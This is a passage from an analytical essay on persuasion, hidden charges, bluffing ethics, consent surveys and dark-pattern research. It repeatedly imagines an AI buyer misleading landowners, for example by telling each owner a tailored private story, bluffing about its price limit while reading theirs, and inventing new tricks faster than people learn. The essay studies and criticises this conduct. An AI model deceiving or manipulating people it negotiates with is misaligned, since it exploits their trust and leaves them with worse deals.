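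The AI then commits to a study that will truthfully identify one villager who would lose. Whoever it identifies, the other two each have an even chance of gaining 150 or losing 100. This is worth 25 on average, so they vote in favour and outvote the third. The proposal therefore always passes, although it was a bad bet for everyone before the study began. Each villager believed only what was true and voted sensibly, but they would have done better on average by refusing the study.

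### New interpretations of known facts

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the persuader controls what the listener learns, and the listener interprets it correctly. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Using Models to Persuade* (2019), both sides already know the facts, and the persuader instead supplies a story about what the facts mean. The listener accepts the story if it makes the facts look more likely than her own explanation does.

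The main example is an investor deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth company. His first two failed and the next three succeeded. Before she sees this record, the investor thinks any success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If she assumes that the rate has stayed the same, which is true in the example, she should put the chance of another success at 57%. The entrepreneur tells her that he learned from his early failures, so only the last three companies count. If she accepts this, she should put the chance at 80%.

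The false story also fits the record better. If the success rate never changed, the chance of seeing exactly two failures followed by three successes is 1.7%. If it changed after the second company, the chance is 8.3%. This comparison unfairly favours the entrepreneur, because he looked at the record before putting the change where it would help him most. If a plot stayed dry for two years and then flooded for three, an AI buyer could similarly tell the owner that the river has become more likely to flood. The owner would find this hard to dismiss, partly because it might be true.

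Fit also limits what a persuader can achieve. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that he cannot raise a listener's belief above her original belief divided by the probability of the facts under her own explanation. They imagine a broker who wants a client, Pat, to invest in a fund that did well last year. Pat thinks that only 20% of such funds are good, and under his own view of the market, results like last year's had a 35% chance. The broker can therefore raise Pat's confidence that the fund is good to 57% (20 divided by 35) but no further. If the broker claimed that only good funds ever have a good year, his explanation would make a good year less likely than Pat's does, and Pat would find his own more convincing.

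This limit is weakest when the facts are surprising, because almost any story then explains them better than the listener can. If the investor were willing to consider every possible story about the entrepreneur, he could persuade her that his chance of success was 99%. More facts don't necessarily protect her. Facts with only one reasonable interpretation limit what the persuader can make her believe, but with enough ambiguous facts, he can lead her to any conclusion that the clear facts do not rule out.

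An honest rival may offer limited protection, because the true explanation often fits the record imperfectly and can lose to a story that fits it better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a rival who cares only about the investor reaching the right belief would do better to tell her a false but better-fitting story that leads to it. The entrepreneur could then raise her estimate only to 76%. If the rival instead wants her to be as pessimistic as possible, the two compete to offer the story that fits best, and her estimate ends up at 50%, where it was before she saw the record. Similarly, an AI adviser that argued against every sale could protect a landowner from the buyer's story but also stop her from learning anything from the flood records.

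These results assume that the listener cannot come up with her own stories and does not account for the persuader having chosen his after seeing the evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main conclusions still hold if listeners are more sceptical of biased persuaders. Even so, an owner who asked the buyer why the record should start in that year would be harder to mislead than the investor in their example.

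Persuasion can harm a lone buyer on average in one of the two models but not in the other. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically leaves real people worse off, limited rationality may be the explanation.

### How competition spreads exploitation

In *Phishing for Phools*, Akerlof and Shiller (2015) argue that competition often harms buyers who reason badly. People often expect it to protect these buyers, because a shop can win them from an exploitative rival by treating them better. Akerlof and Shiller define "phishing" as getting people to do what serves the phisherman's interests rather than their own, and a "phool" as someone who falls for it. In a phishing equilibrium, firms have taken every profitable chance to exploit buyers' weaknesses.

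The first firm to notice and exploit a weakness in buyers earns unusually high profits, and others copy the idea. Firms that refuse on principle earn less, so they find it harder to pay for good locations or keep their prices down. One of Akerlof and Shiller's favourite examples is Cinnabon, which sells cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping malls, where the smell reaches people who had not planned to eat one. *Phools and Their Money*, Econlib's review of their book, quotes their claim that if Cinnabon had not done this, "sooner or later someone else would have had a similar" idea.

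Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid rating agencies to judge how safe their mortgage investments were. An agency that gave a low rating could expect no more business from that bank. A Cato Institute review of Akerlof and Shiller's book describes their account, in which agencies gave undeserved high ratings and investors believed them.

Nobody in this process has to understand psychology or want to hurt anyone. The market rewards whatever sells, much as training could reward an AI for any pattern of conversation that ends in a signature. The legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar had already argued in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (1999) that because people's biases are systematic, firms that happen to exploit them will do better than firms that don't, whether or not any manager knows why. They called the result market manipulation and drew their main evidence from the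 tobacco industry.

### The hidden charge

Akerlof and Shiller argue mostly through stories, which makes it hard to tell when competition would protect buyers. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) gives a precise answer for one common trick, in which a firm advertises a low price for a product and makes its money on an extra that buyers forget about, such as printer ink.

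If all buyers were rational, hiding the price of the ink would not work. They would assume that a firm with cheap ink would say so, and that silence meant the ink was expensive, so firms would have good reason to publish their prices. Gabaix and Laibson add some naive buyers, who do not think about an extra such as ink unless someone draws their attention to it. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

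Suppose a product costs a firm 100 to make, and the firm can charge up to 60 for an extra that costs it nothing to provide. Half of the buyers are naive. The other half know about the charge and can avoid it, but they would pay 20 to be spared the trouble of doing so. Competition drives firms' overall profit to zero.

A firm expects to collect 60 from half of its customers, an average of 30 per customer. Competition forces it to lower its advertised price by that 30, to 70. Naive buyers pay 70 plus another 60, for a total of 130. Informed buyers pay 70 and avoid the extra charge through effort equivalent to 20, for a total of 90. The firm breaks even, and the naive buyers' extra payments fund the informed buyers' discount.

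Now suppose an honest firm enters the market. It charges 100, includes the extra for free, and runs advertisements that explain the other firms' trick. A naive buyer who misses the advertisements sees a price of 100 next to prices of 70 and buys from another firm. A naive buyer who understands them becomes an informed buyer, but she can then get the product from a dishonest firm for a total of 90, so the honest firm doesn't win her business. The dishonest firms have no reason to explain the charge either, because each buyer they taught would cost them 60. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

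They also show that hiding the charge stops working when the share of naive buyers falls below the cost of avoiding the charge divided by the charge itself, which here is 20 divided by 60, or one third. If only a quarter of buyers were naive, the advertised price would be 85, and an informed buyer would face a total of 105. The honest firm could then attract her by charging 100.

Teaching some buyers to spot the trick can leave the others paying more, unless it reaches enough people to end the trick altogether. If the naive share fell from 50% to 40%, firms would collect less from the hidden charge and would raise the advertised price to 76. The remaining naive buyers would then pay 136 instead of 130. More people would also go to the trouble of avoiding an extra that costs nothing to provide, and that effort would be wasted.

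### Finding each person's weak point

A shop that prices everything at 9.99 exploits a bias that many customers share, but it has to show the same price to customers without that bias. Hanson and Kysar had explained how markets come to exploit such shared biases. In *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), the legal scholar Ryan Calo argued that firms could now find out which biases each person has. When people shop through phones and computers, a firm can record how each of them behaves, learn what sways them, and choose the moment when they are easiest to sway. Calo imagined a man who is trying to eat less and gets a message from the nearest doughnut shop just when he is least likely to resist.

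Schwartzstein and Sunderam's broker example shows why private messages are useful to a persuader. Besides Pat, the broker has a more optimistic client, Oscar, who thinks that 40% of such funds are good but sees nothing surprising in last year's results. The broker can persuade both to invest by talking to them separately, but not through a newsletter that they both read. Any story that convinces Oscar must make good results look fairly ordinary, and after hearing the most favourable story of that kind, Pat thinks the fund has only a 38% chance of being good. An AI that talks to every landowner in private avoids this constraint because it can tell each one a different story.

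In Gabaix and Laibson's market, targeting would lower the total price naive buyers pay and raise the price informed buyers pay. If firms could recognise naive buyers and offer them a separate price, they would compete for the 60 in hidden charges that each one pays by cutting her advertised price to 40. She would pay 100 in total, less than the 130 she paid when firms could not recognise her, because she would no longer be funding the informed buyers' discount. Informed buyers would lose that discount and also pay 100.

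Targeting can still harm buyers. A woman who values the product at only 80 might buy it because it seems to cost 40, then pay 100 in total and lose 20. More importantly, the benefit of targeting comes entirely from competition. A firm with no rivals that could recognise naive buyers could charge each of them everything she was willing to pay for the product and then add 60. An AI buyer that understood an owner far better than its competitors did would be in a similar position.

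### Whose mistake is it?

Critics have asked what justifies the claim in *Phishing for Phools* that people are choosing badly. Sarah Skwire charged the book with contempt for the choices of poorer people. The Claremont Review of Books complained more mildly that Akerlof and Shiller "apparently disapprove of sugary pastries". A traveller who smells a cinnamon roll and buys one may simply enjoy it, and she may know that it is bad for her. Similarly, in Barnhill's example, a baker who puts cookies in his window to draw people in is not manipulating them.

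The objection is a good one for pastries, and it matters even more for poor people, who often have to choose between options that would look foolish to someone with savings. A woman who takes out an expensive loan to repair the car she drives to work may have made the best decision open to her. If so, an economist who counts her as a phool is wrong, because she took the loan for lack of money and not through poor judgement.

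The hidden charge is harder to defend in this way. The naive buyer who pays 130 wants the same product as the informed buyer who pays 90, and she would have avoided the charge if she had known about it. Her own preferences are enough to show that she made a mistake. The Claremont review concedes that one cannot defend the market by saying consumers know what they are buying if they don't. So a reasonable test is whether a person would make the same choice if she understood what it would cost her. The owner in version B of the plot sale, who did not know about the planned road, probably would not. The test gives no clear answer in version D, where the buyer has changed what she wants.

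### Reputation and learning

Another objection is that exploitation should not last. Buyers learn from nasty surprises and tell their friends, and firms that want repeat business must protect their reputations. In 1995 the economist Carl Shapiro argued that manufacturers could profit by telling buyers the full cost and offering them a better deal overall. Gabaix and Laibson wrote partly in reply to him, arguing that the honest firm would fail to attract customers.

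Gabaix and Laibson take learning more seriously, and they extend their model so that people face the same charge many times and naive buyers eventually catch on. Suppose everyone faces the charge five times. If naive buyers need four payments to learn, the hidden charge survives whenever at least 42% of buyers start out naive, so it survives in the example above. If they learn after two payments, the model guarantees its survival only when at least 83% start out naive. Quick learning can therefore end a hidden charge that the honest firm's advertisements could not. Gabaix and Laibson expect any particular hidden charge to fade over time, but they also expect firms to invent new ones, while new customers arrive and old customers forget.

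Learning from experience is of little use to someone who sells the family land once in her life, and her neighbours can learn from her mistake only if the buyer uses the same methods on them. Reputation may help her more, at least if the buyer hopes to buy the rest of the valley and the owners there discuss their deals. But an owner who is satisfied with a bad deal will not warn anyone about it.

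The Econlib review objects that Akerlof and Shiller make phishing seem pervasive and unavoidable. It compares the behaviour they describe to the crude advertising emails of the 1990s, which annoyed nearly everyone and presumably continued because a few people bought something. The comparison also suggests a remedy, since spam filters eventually became effective without requiring every reader to become wiser. Akerlof and Shiller believe that knowledge, reform and regulation can reduce trickery, so they do not treat their equilibrium as inevitable. A CFA Institute review states their claim with the necessary condition: if there is no regulation, someone will always exploit our irrational tendencies.

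Regulators have weaknesses too. The Cato Institute review complains that Akerlof and Shiller's account of the financial crisis leaves out bad government policy and the government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their book does have a chapter on phishing in politics, in which politicians tell voters one thing and donors another. But if voters are as easy to phish as shoppers, the government they elect may not protect them. Gabaix and Laibson discuss compulsory disclosure, warning labels and limits on what firms may charge for extras, but they warn that each could fail or do harm. In their model, a limit of 20 on the hidden charge would solve the problem, because the advertised price would rise to 80 and everybody would pay 100. A real regulator would have to know which charges to limit, and firms could invent others in response.

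### A far more capable persuader

A more capable persuader would change some of these results much more than others. It would gain very little against a perfectly rational buyer, because a human seller with a well-designed test already leaves that buyer with no gain. It would gain more in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, since it could search through far more facts and find a better story for each listener. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the need for computing resources, in brains or machines, as a main reason persuasive messages are hard to produce. If that is right, cheap computation would make it worthwhile to prepare an individual argument for someone whose land is worth only a few thousand.

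The AI's effect on the market with a hidden charge depends on which parameters it changes. In each row of the table, firms still compete until they make no profit.

| What changes | Advertised price | Total cost to a naive buyer | Total cost to an informed buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 130 | 90 |
| AI sellers raise the hidden charge to 90 | 55 | 145 | 75 |
| AI assistants cut the cost of avoiding the charge to 5 | 70 | 130 | 75 |
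| Sellers can recognise naive buyers | 40 for naive buyers | 100 | 100 |
| Everyone is informed | 80, plus an open charge of 20 | No naive buyers | 100 |

The row about assistants is the least intuitive. Assistants that lower the cost of avoiding the charge protect only the buyers who use them, and they make hiding the charge easier to sustain. With an avoidance cost of 5, hiding the charge survives as long as more than one buyer in twelve is naive, compared with one in three before. Informed buyers would have even more reason to shop at dishonest firms, and an honest rival would find it even harder to compete. Assistants would end the practice only if nearly everyone used one and the assistants never overlooked the charge.

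A capable system could also defeat learning by inventing new tricks faster than people discover the old ones. Gabaix and Laibson assume that firms set their prices and decide what to hide only once, so a naive buyer has just one lesson to learn. If the seller changed its approach after every conversation, she would have to learn a new lesson each time.

Competition limits what sellers can keep in all of these cases. When firms cannot recognise naive buyers, those buyers pay too much, but the firms pass the money on in lower advertised prices and make no profit. A single AI that could out-persuade every rival would not have to pass on anything. Akerlof and Shiller's argument suggests that where many firms compete to exploit people, one scrupulous company could not end the practice by refusing to take part. If one system did all the buying, its owners could decide to stop exploiting people,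 but if they didn't, the people selling to it would have no other buyer.

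## What negotiators and the public accept: bluffing, deception and consent in surveys

The firms in the economic models use any profitable trick, but people who bargain with each other also care which tricks are fair. A landowner's friend can expect a frank answer when he asks for the lowest price she would accept, but a buyer can't. If she told the buyer that she would settle for 100,000, he would have little reason to offer more. Most people would let her keep that figure to herself, and many would let her say, falsely, that she won't go below 120,000. An AI buyer could claim the same permission to bluff about the most it would pay.

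### Business as poker

In 1968 Albert Carr defended bluffing in the *Harvard Business Review* by comparing business to poker. According to the summary in *A Critique of "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"* (Kirkpatrick, 2002), Carr held that business has the ethics of a game, which allow bluffing and telling less than the whole truth even though private ethics do not. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand doesn't wrong the others, because they all accepted the rules when they sat down.

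This defence depends partly on facts about business people. The teaching notes *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"* list its factual claims separately from its moral ones. The factual claims include that ordinary business practices break the rules of private morality, that many or most business people accept these practices anyway, and that nobody can survive or succeed in business without them.

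Sherwood's *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021) rejects the comparison with poker. He imagines Zach trying to sell a packaging machine to Abe. No customer has shown any interest in it, and Zach's boss would almost give one away to get it tested. When Abe asks for a discount, Zach tells him that other customers are very interested and that his boss will not allow one. If Abe had really agreed to such lies, Zach could openly add that his claims may or may not be true, but then Abe would ignore them. Zach lies because he hopes Abe will at least partly believe him, so he can't be relying on Abe's agreement to be lied to.

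Sherwood also argues that many negotiators have never agreed to be lied to. They may expect lies, but someone who has to live in a dangerous neighbourhood may expect a mugging without consenting to one. Business also affects people who took no part in the negotiation. For example, if Abe pays more for the machine, patients may pay more for their medicine.

Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, thinks people can consent to lies without making them pointless. In the parlour game Liar, Liar, players score by getting each other to believe false stories about their lives. Everyone has agreed to this, but the lies still work because listeners don't know which stories are false. Strudler nonetheless agrees with Sherwood that negotiators don't generally consent to lies, just as a passenger who accepts a lift from a man who sometimes drives drunk, hoping he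 is sober today, has not consented to drunk driving.

### Taking the risk of a bluff

Strudler defends some bluffing without relying on consent. He imagines Paolo, a puritan who announces at a poker game that lying is wrong and that he does not consent to it. The other players laugh, and he joins the game anyway. Strudler thinks they may still bluff him, because Paolo has assumed the risk. A person assumes a risk if she exposes herself to it knowingly and voluntarily, and if it is fair to impose it on her.

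The requirement of fairness comes from cases like that of Ida, a factory worker who disables a flimsy safety device and injures herself. She knew the danger, but courts have let workers like her recover damages because the manufacturer should have made the device harder to disable. Strudler would say that Ida assumed the risk only if the device had been good and she had needed extraordinary cunning to disable it.

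Strudler thinks lies about reservation prices usually pass both tests. Each side wants some idea of the other's limit, but whoever reveals hers first invites the other to push her to it. Exaggeration protects both sides while they work towards a price. He does not extend this defence to lies about important features of the deal, which can stop a buyer from getting what she thinks she is paying for, or to lies told to a naive negotiator who doesn't know that people bluff.

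Strudler's main example comes from Madrid, where he asked a taxi driver to move about ten boxes. The driver said there were far too many and kept shaking his head when Strudler offered to pay extra, so Strudler gave up and rented a car. The driver cursed him for refusing to bargain. Strudler thinks the lie conveyed something true, that the trip would be expensive. But it also lost the driver the job, and it was literally a lie about what would fit in the taxi. Zach, too, lied about the facts when he invented other customers to support his bluff about price. In practice, therefore, lies about one's limit are harder to separate from lies about the facts than Strudler suggests.

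Another difficulty is whether people voluntarily take the risk of being lied to. Sherwood concedes that tourists haggling over souvenirs in a bazaar may have agreed to hear lies, because they can easily do without the souvenirs. He denies that this is true of people buying food or shelter, or of managers whose jobs require them to negotiate. He objects to Strudler's argument on the same grounds, saying that people who have no real choice about bargaining don't assume the risk, because others impose it on them. By this reasoning, an owner who would happily keep her plot may have agreed to hear lies, but not if she must sell it to pay her debts.

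### What negotiators say and do

Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue (2000), in *Extending and testing a five factor model*, asked MBA students on a semester-long negotiation course to rate 30 deceptive tactics on a seven-point scale from inappropriate to appropriate. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which items people rate alike, and got five groups. An earlier survey of business students, *Ethical and Unethical Bargaining Tactics* (1998), had found five very similar groups in each of two samples. Pollack, in *How SINS ful Are You?*, lists the categories on the 2000 scale:

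- traditional competitive bargaining, such as opening with an exaggerated demand
- misrepresentation, such as giving false information to support one's position
- false promises
- attacking an opponent's network, for instance by undermining him with his boss
- inappropriate information gathering, such as paying an opponent's colleagues for what they know

Researchers who use the scale generally treat competitive bargaining as ethical and the other four categories as questionable. By that standard, the low opening offer in version C of the plot sale is ordinary bargaining, while an invented deadline is misrepresentation. This only partly supports Carr. Negotiators do seem to share some rules, but those rules allow much less than "anything short of breaking the law". The respondents were also students of negotiation, who are more likely than a landowner to know which tactics to expect.

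Sherwood reviews evidence from a wider public. Vincent-Wayne Mitchell and Joseph Chan used interviews and 240 questionnaires to compare how British consumers judged 50 kinds of unethical behaviour, six of which involved lying. Consumers thought lying about one's finances while negotiating for a new car was less wrong than any of the other lies except lying about one's age to get a pint of beer. They considered it worse to tell a waiter falsely that the soup was cold.

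Negotiators go well beyond what Strudler would permit. In a simulation by Karl Aquino and Thomas Becker, which Sherwood also describes, 96 MBA students acted for a vehicle manufacturer that was buying a part from a supplier. They knew the part would be obsolete in three years, which made the contract less attractive to the supplier. When the supplier asked directly how long the contract was likely to last, 55% lied, 43% concealed the truth and 2% told it. These buyers were in much the same position as the buyer in version B, who knows about the planned road. Their lies concerned the value of the deal and not just their own limit, so Strudler's argument does not justify them.

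Such results show only how often students in a role-play lie, so they don't prove that everyone plays the game, as Carr might claim. The suppliers presumably asked because they wanted a true answer. Lying can be very common even among people who don't think they are entitled to lie. In an eight-country study that Sherwood cites, at least 80% of students in every country misstated their plant's production capacity, yet the researchers concluded that people in all the cultures felt bad about lying.

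### Agreement obtained by a lie

In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers asked American adults about stories in which a person agrees to something only because of a lie. In each story, the liar knows of a fact that would make the person refuse and lies about it. Respondents rated how much the person had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

In one story, a couple ask whether a house has termites, the seller falsely says it doesn't, and they buy it. The 48 respondents rated the couple's consent at 73 on average. In another, a surgeon tells a patient that his insurance will cover an optional ankle operation, knowing that it won't and that the patient would refuse to pay for it himself. The 97 respondents rated the patient's consent at 67 on average, and 35% gave the full 100. When police officers looking for guns said they were only looking for drugs, 58 respondents rated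 the householder's consent to the search at 82. Sommers repeated five of her stories with a nationally representative sample of 252 people, most of whom also thought the deceived person had consented.

The termite story closely resembles the sale of Bill's bicycle, which Mandava and Millum regard as a clear case of invalid consent. Respondents still thought such deception was wrong. In a story about a man who conceals his marriage from a woman who refuses to sleep with married men, 100 respondents rated her consent at 77 and the wrongness of his behaviour at 85.

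To test whether respondents meant only that the person had said yes, Sommers compared agreement won by a lie with no agreement at all, in one sexual and one medical story. Respondents thought the offender deserved less punishment if he had first tricked the other person into agreeing, so they gave the agreement some moral weight. In another experiment, threats and intoxication undermined consent in a way that lies did not. Sommers also found that a lie about the nature of the activity counts against consent more than a lie about a side issue.

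None of this settles whether the couple should be able to return the house, because a respondent could consistently say both that they consented to the purchase and that the seller must refund them. US law generally lets buyers cancel in such a case, but Sommers worries that victims may not complain because they think they have given up their rights. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, found that telling consumers about laws against deception changed their views of contracts induced by fraud, but did not fully overcome their sense that the contract's terms are final.

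Putting an agreement in writing may strengthen this feeling. Sommers and Bohns (2026), in *Forms of Commitment*, asked people in a laboratory to consent to an unrestricted search of their smartphones. People asked in writing reported feeling more pressure to agree than those asked aloud. In a separate study, participants thought written consent was more binding. An owner who signed an AI buyer's contract might therefore feel bound by it even after learning about the road.

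The liars in these stories, such as the house seller and the surgeon, are human. Respondents might judge an AI more harshly, or they might blame the owner more for having trusted it. A researcher could test this by giving one group the original termite story and another group the same story with an AI selling the house.

### Having judgement and failing to use it

Many hard sales involve no lie, only a customer who doesn't think. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, compared people who make a reasoned decision that fits their values, people who can but don't, and people who can't. In one story, a doctor offers Marvin ankle surgery, and Marvin either weighs it up carefully, agrees without thinking, or is incapable of weighing it up.

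A second experiment used more specific failures. Marvin agreed to surgery on impulse, under peer pressure, without informing himself, or because of a superstition, and the story described surgery as the wrong choice for him.

In the third, Jessica is in hospital when Sam asks if he can sell her diamond bracelet, which is precious to her. He cares only about the money and suspects she will regret it. She says yes, and he sells it online to Melanie, who knows none of this. The table gives average agreement, from 1 to 7, that the consent was valid, and the share of respondents who said Melanie was now the rightful owner.

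| The person who says yes | Surgery, sex or police entry (364 respondents) | Surgery, specific failures (384) | Bracelet (153) | Melanie owns the bracelet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can decide well and does | 5.98 | 6.15 | 5.84 | 81% |
| Can decide well but doesn't | 6.38 | 5.93 | 4.80 | 57% |
| Cannot decide well | 4.78 | 5.21 | 2.75 | 21% |

In the first two experiments, failing to think did not significantly lower the ratings of consent. It did in the bracelet story, though most respondents still said that the bracelet was Melanie's. Respondents also doubted that the Jessica who didn't think could decide rationally, although the story said she was perfectly capable, and this doubt may explain part of the drop. The researchers also excluded about half of the people they recruited for this experiment, nearly all for failing attention checks.

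Respondents judged who owned the bracelet separately from whether Sam had behaved well. When Jessica agreed without thinking, they mostly thought Sam was wrong to sell it, but a majority said that Melanie could keep it. By the same reasoning, they might say that an owner who signed during a countdown had validly agreed, even if the buyer had behaved badly.

It would be risky to extend this to a superhuman persuader. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers set aside interference by other people, so they did not test a buyer who tries to stop the owner from thinking. The results also don't show whether respondents would say that someone facing an almost irresistible persuader still has the capacity to decide for herself, or has temporarily lost it like Jessica on heavy medication.

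Even a unanimous survey could not settle whether consent is valid. Sommers herself says that surveying the public does not tell us what is morally right, and philosophers who think that fraud invalidates consent have arguments that survey results don't answer. Surveys are more useful for finding out what people expect, which can affect whether a statement misleads anyone. If owners know that buyers exaggerate, a buyer who says "I can't go above 90,000" misleads them less. Strudler's argument also depends on such knowledge, because only someone who knows that people bluff can knowingly take the risk of being bluffed. But these expectations come from bargaining with other people, and an owner may not know what an AI can do.

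### When only one side can bluff

Strudler says that a car seller who lies about her reservation price protects herself "in a way that is equally and fairly open to you". This suggests a parity condition, under which one side may bluff only if the other has a fair chance to do the same.

Suppose the owner would sell the plot for as little as 100,000 and the buyer would pay up to 140,000. If both bluff about equally well, they might settle near 120,000. Now suppose the buyer is an AI that can work out her limit from the way she writes, while she cannot tell when it is lying. When she says she needs 125,000, the AI knows she would take less. It claims it can't go above 101,000, and she believes it and sells at that price. She still does better than by keeping the plot, but the buyer gets 39,000 of the 40,000 they had to divide.

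If parity meant equal skill, hardly anyone could fairly bluff, since experienced dealers have always bargained with beginners. In poker, a champion may bluff a weak player but may not look at her cards. The AI in the example comes closer to looking at the owner's cards, because her bluffs have no real chance of working. Where ordinary skill ends is a matter of degree, and Strudler does not say how unequal the two sides may be. If the owner were warned that the AI bluffs, she would no longer be naive, but parity would not be restored, because she still couldn't tell which of its claims were false and it would still know her limit.

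The reasons for allowing bluffs also apply poorly to such a buyer. Strudler allows them because they protect each side from being pushed to its limit. An AI whose limit the owner cannot discover already has that protection, and it can decline to say how high it would go. The philosopher Thomas Carson argues that negotiators may lie about their position in self-defence, provided that the other side is doing the same and its lies are likely to harm them. Sherwood objects that a lie you have seen through can hardly harm you. Carson answers that even a failed lie can unsettle a person into revealing too much, but this would not happen to an AI that sees through the owner's bluffs and stays calm.

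The landowner still has both reasons for bluffing, so she may be entitled to exaggerate while the AI is not. This double standard follows from the purpose of permitting bluffs, which is to protect people who would otherwise be exposed. Ida's case also counts against the company that runs the AI. If the company could easily stop the AI from lying about its limit, making the landowner bear the risk is unfair.

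The two sides might be evenly matched again if the owner had her own agent that could bluff and detect bluffs as well as the buyer can, and that kept her limit secret. Strudler's defence would then cover both sides' claims about their limits, but not a lie about the road. It also would not explain the original sale at 70,000, because a bluff about the buyer's limit gives the owner no reason to accept less than her own limit.

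## What human sellers do: website audits, field data and experiments

Surveys measure which tactics people say are acceptable. To find out what sellers do and how buyers respond, researchers have searched websites, tracked customers' records and run experiments.

When a tactic raises sales, we still need to know why. Buyers may have made a mistake by their own standards, the tactic may have bypassed their reason, or buyers may have made a reasonable choice that the researchers dislike.

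### Dark patterns on shopping websites

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, searched about 11,000 popular English-language shopping websites for dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Their program found up to five product pages on each site, added the products to the basket and continued towards the checkout, saving text along the way. The researchers removed duplicates from the roughly 13 million pieces of text collected, used software to sort the rest into 10,277 groups of similar wording, and read through the groups for possible dark patterns.

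"Dark Patterns at Scale" found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the shopping sites it checked. More popular sites were more likely to have them. The table lists some of the 15 types.

| Type | What the customer meets | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Low-stock message | A notice that few items are left | 632 |
| Countdown timer | A clock running down to the end of a deal | 393 |
| Activity message | News of what other customers are viewing or buying | 313 |
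| Confirmshaming | Wording that shames people for refusing | 169 |
| Pressured selling | A more expensive version, selected in advance or pushed | 67 |
| Hard to cancel | An easy way in and a difficult way out | 31 |
| Hidden subscription | A recurring fee presented as a single payment or a free trial | 14 |
| Hidden costs | Charges that first appear just before payment | 5 |

The true numbers must be higher, because the program read only text and would have missed designs that relied on colour or layout. In a test on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout from only 66, which may partly explain why it found so few hidden costs.

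An audit like this shows what sellers try, but not whether it works. It also depends on the researchers' judgement of what to count. For example, low-stock messages made up about a third of the total, but a customer may be glad to know that only two coats are left, if that is true. To find out which messages were false, Mathur and colleagues had their program return every four hours for five days to sites whose messages changed. They identified 234 deceptive patterns on 183 sites. A shopper who hurries because of a timer that will start again is acting on a false belief, which is a reason beyond taste to object to the timer.

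The researchers also found 22 outside companies that supplied ready-made dark patterns. Two of them openly advertised features for producing deceptive messages. Such suppliers make it easier for these methods to spread through competition.

A 2024 check by the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network, through which national authorities cooperate, found a much higher rate. Officials examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions, and nearly 76% used at least one possible dark pattern. They looked only at subscription sellers and could notice designs that a text search would miss, so the result doesn't show that the practice had become seven times as common. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, a 2026 paper, considers whether agents built on language models could do such audits.

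### Gym members who stay at home

Gyms are a good place to study whether people choose contracts that suit them, because many clubs record every visit. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England clubs over three years. At two clubs, customers could pay by the month, pay for a year in advance, or buy ten visits for $100.

Members who paid a full monthly fee of more than $70 came 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them over $17. Four in five would have paid less for the same visits with ten-visit passes. Over a whole membership, the average member in this group spent about $1,400 and could have saved about $600.

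DellaVigna and Malmendier think most of these people were too confident about their future selves. They asked 48 gym-goers in a shopping mall how often they expected to go in the next month, and the average answer was 9.5 times. At that rate, a monthly fee of $75 comes to about $8 a visit, which is cheaper than the pass. When asked to suppose they would go only five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the pass.

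The survey was small, and the people in the mall were not the members whose visits the clubs had recorded. A later trial compared predictions and visits for the same people. Quartz reports that 836 new gym members expected to go three times a week on average, but they went twice in the first week and once a week after eight weeks.

Members were also slow to leave. Monthly contracts renewed automatically until the member cancelled in person or in writing, and on average 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that a rational person who had stopped going would delay cancelling by a few days at most. Annual contracts expired unless the member signed up again. Monthly members paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after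 the first year.

Some members may have chosen the monthly fee to push themselves to exercise, which would be a sensible reason to overpay, but this cannot explain why people took months to cancel. DellaVigna and Malmendier concede that sales pressure from the clubs' staff could explain most of what they found, though not the inflated predictions. They ruled out a simple lack of information for one group, the members of a health plan that told them they could pay $6 a visit. Those who chose the monthly contract anyway paid an average of $10.31 a visit.

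This is good evidence that the members made a mistake, because it relies on their own predictions and not on anyone's view of how much they should exercise. It is poor evidence that the clubs bypassed anyone's reason, since the members seem to have thought about the contract and got a fact about themselves wrong. A club that looked at its attendance records would have known that fact better than they did.

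### Fees at the beginning or the end

StubHub, a website where people resell event tickets, ran a more direct test in August 2015. Until then it had included its fees, about 15% of the ticket price, in the first price a visitor saw. For less than two weeks, it hid the fees from a randomly chosen half of its American visitors until they reached the checkout. Blake, Moshary and colleagues analysed the results, which covered several million visitors, in *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2020).

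Visitors who saw the fees late spent almost 21% more than those who saw them from the start. They were 14% more likely to buy at least once, and those who bought spent 5% more, partly because they chose better seats. The fees put people off when they appeared. Only 19% of the visitors who reached the final page with late fees went on to buy, compared with 33% of those who had known the full price all along. But late fees led so many more visitors to pick out a ticket that StubHub still sold more. It then moved the whole site to late fees. In August 2024, according to Deceptive Design, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued the company over its hidden fees and other tactics.

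Everyone in the experiment saw the total before paying, so it is hard to say what mistake the buyers made. A buyer willing to spend $100 might pick a ticket listed at $100 and learn at the checkout that it costs $115. She could go back and find one listed at $87, which would come to about $100 with the fee. Blake and colleagues suggest that some people don't do this because searching takes effort, and that others dislike giving up a ticket they have begun to think of as theirs.

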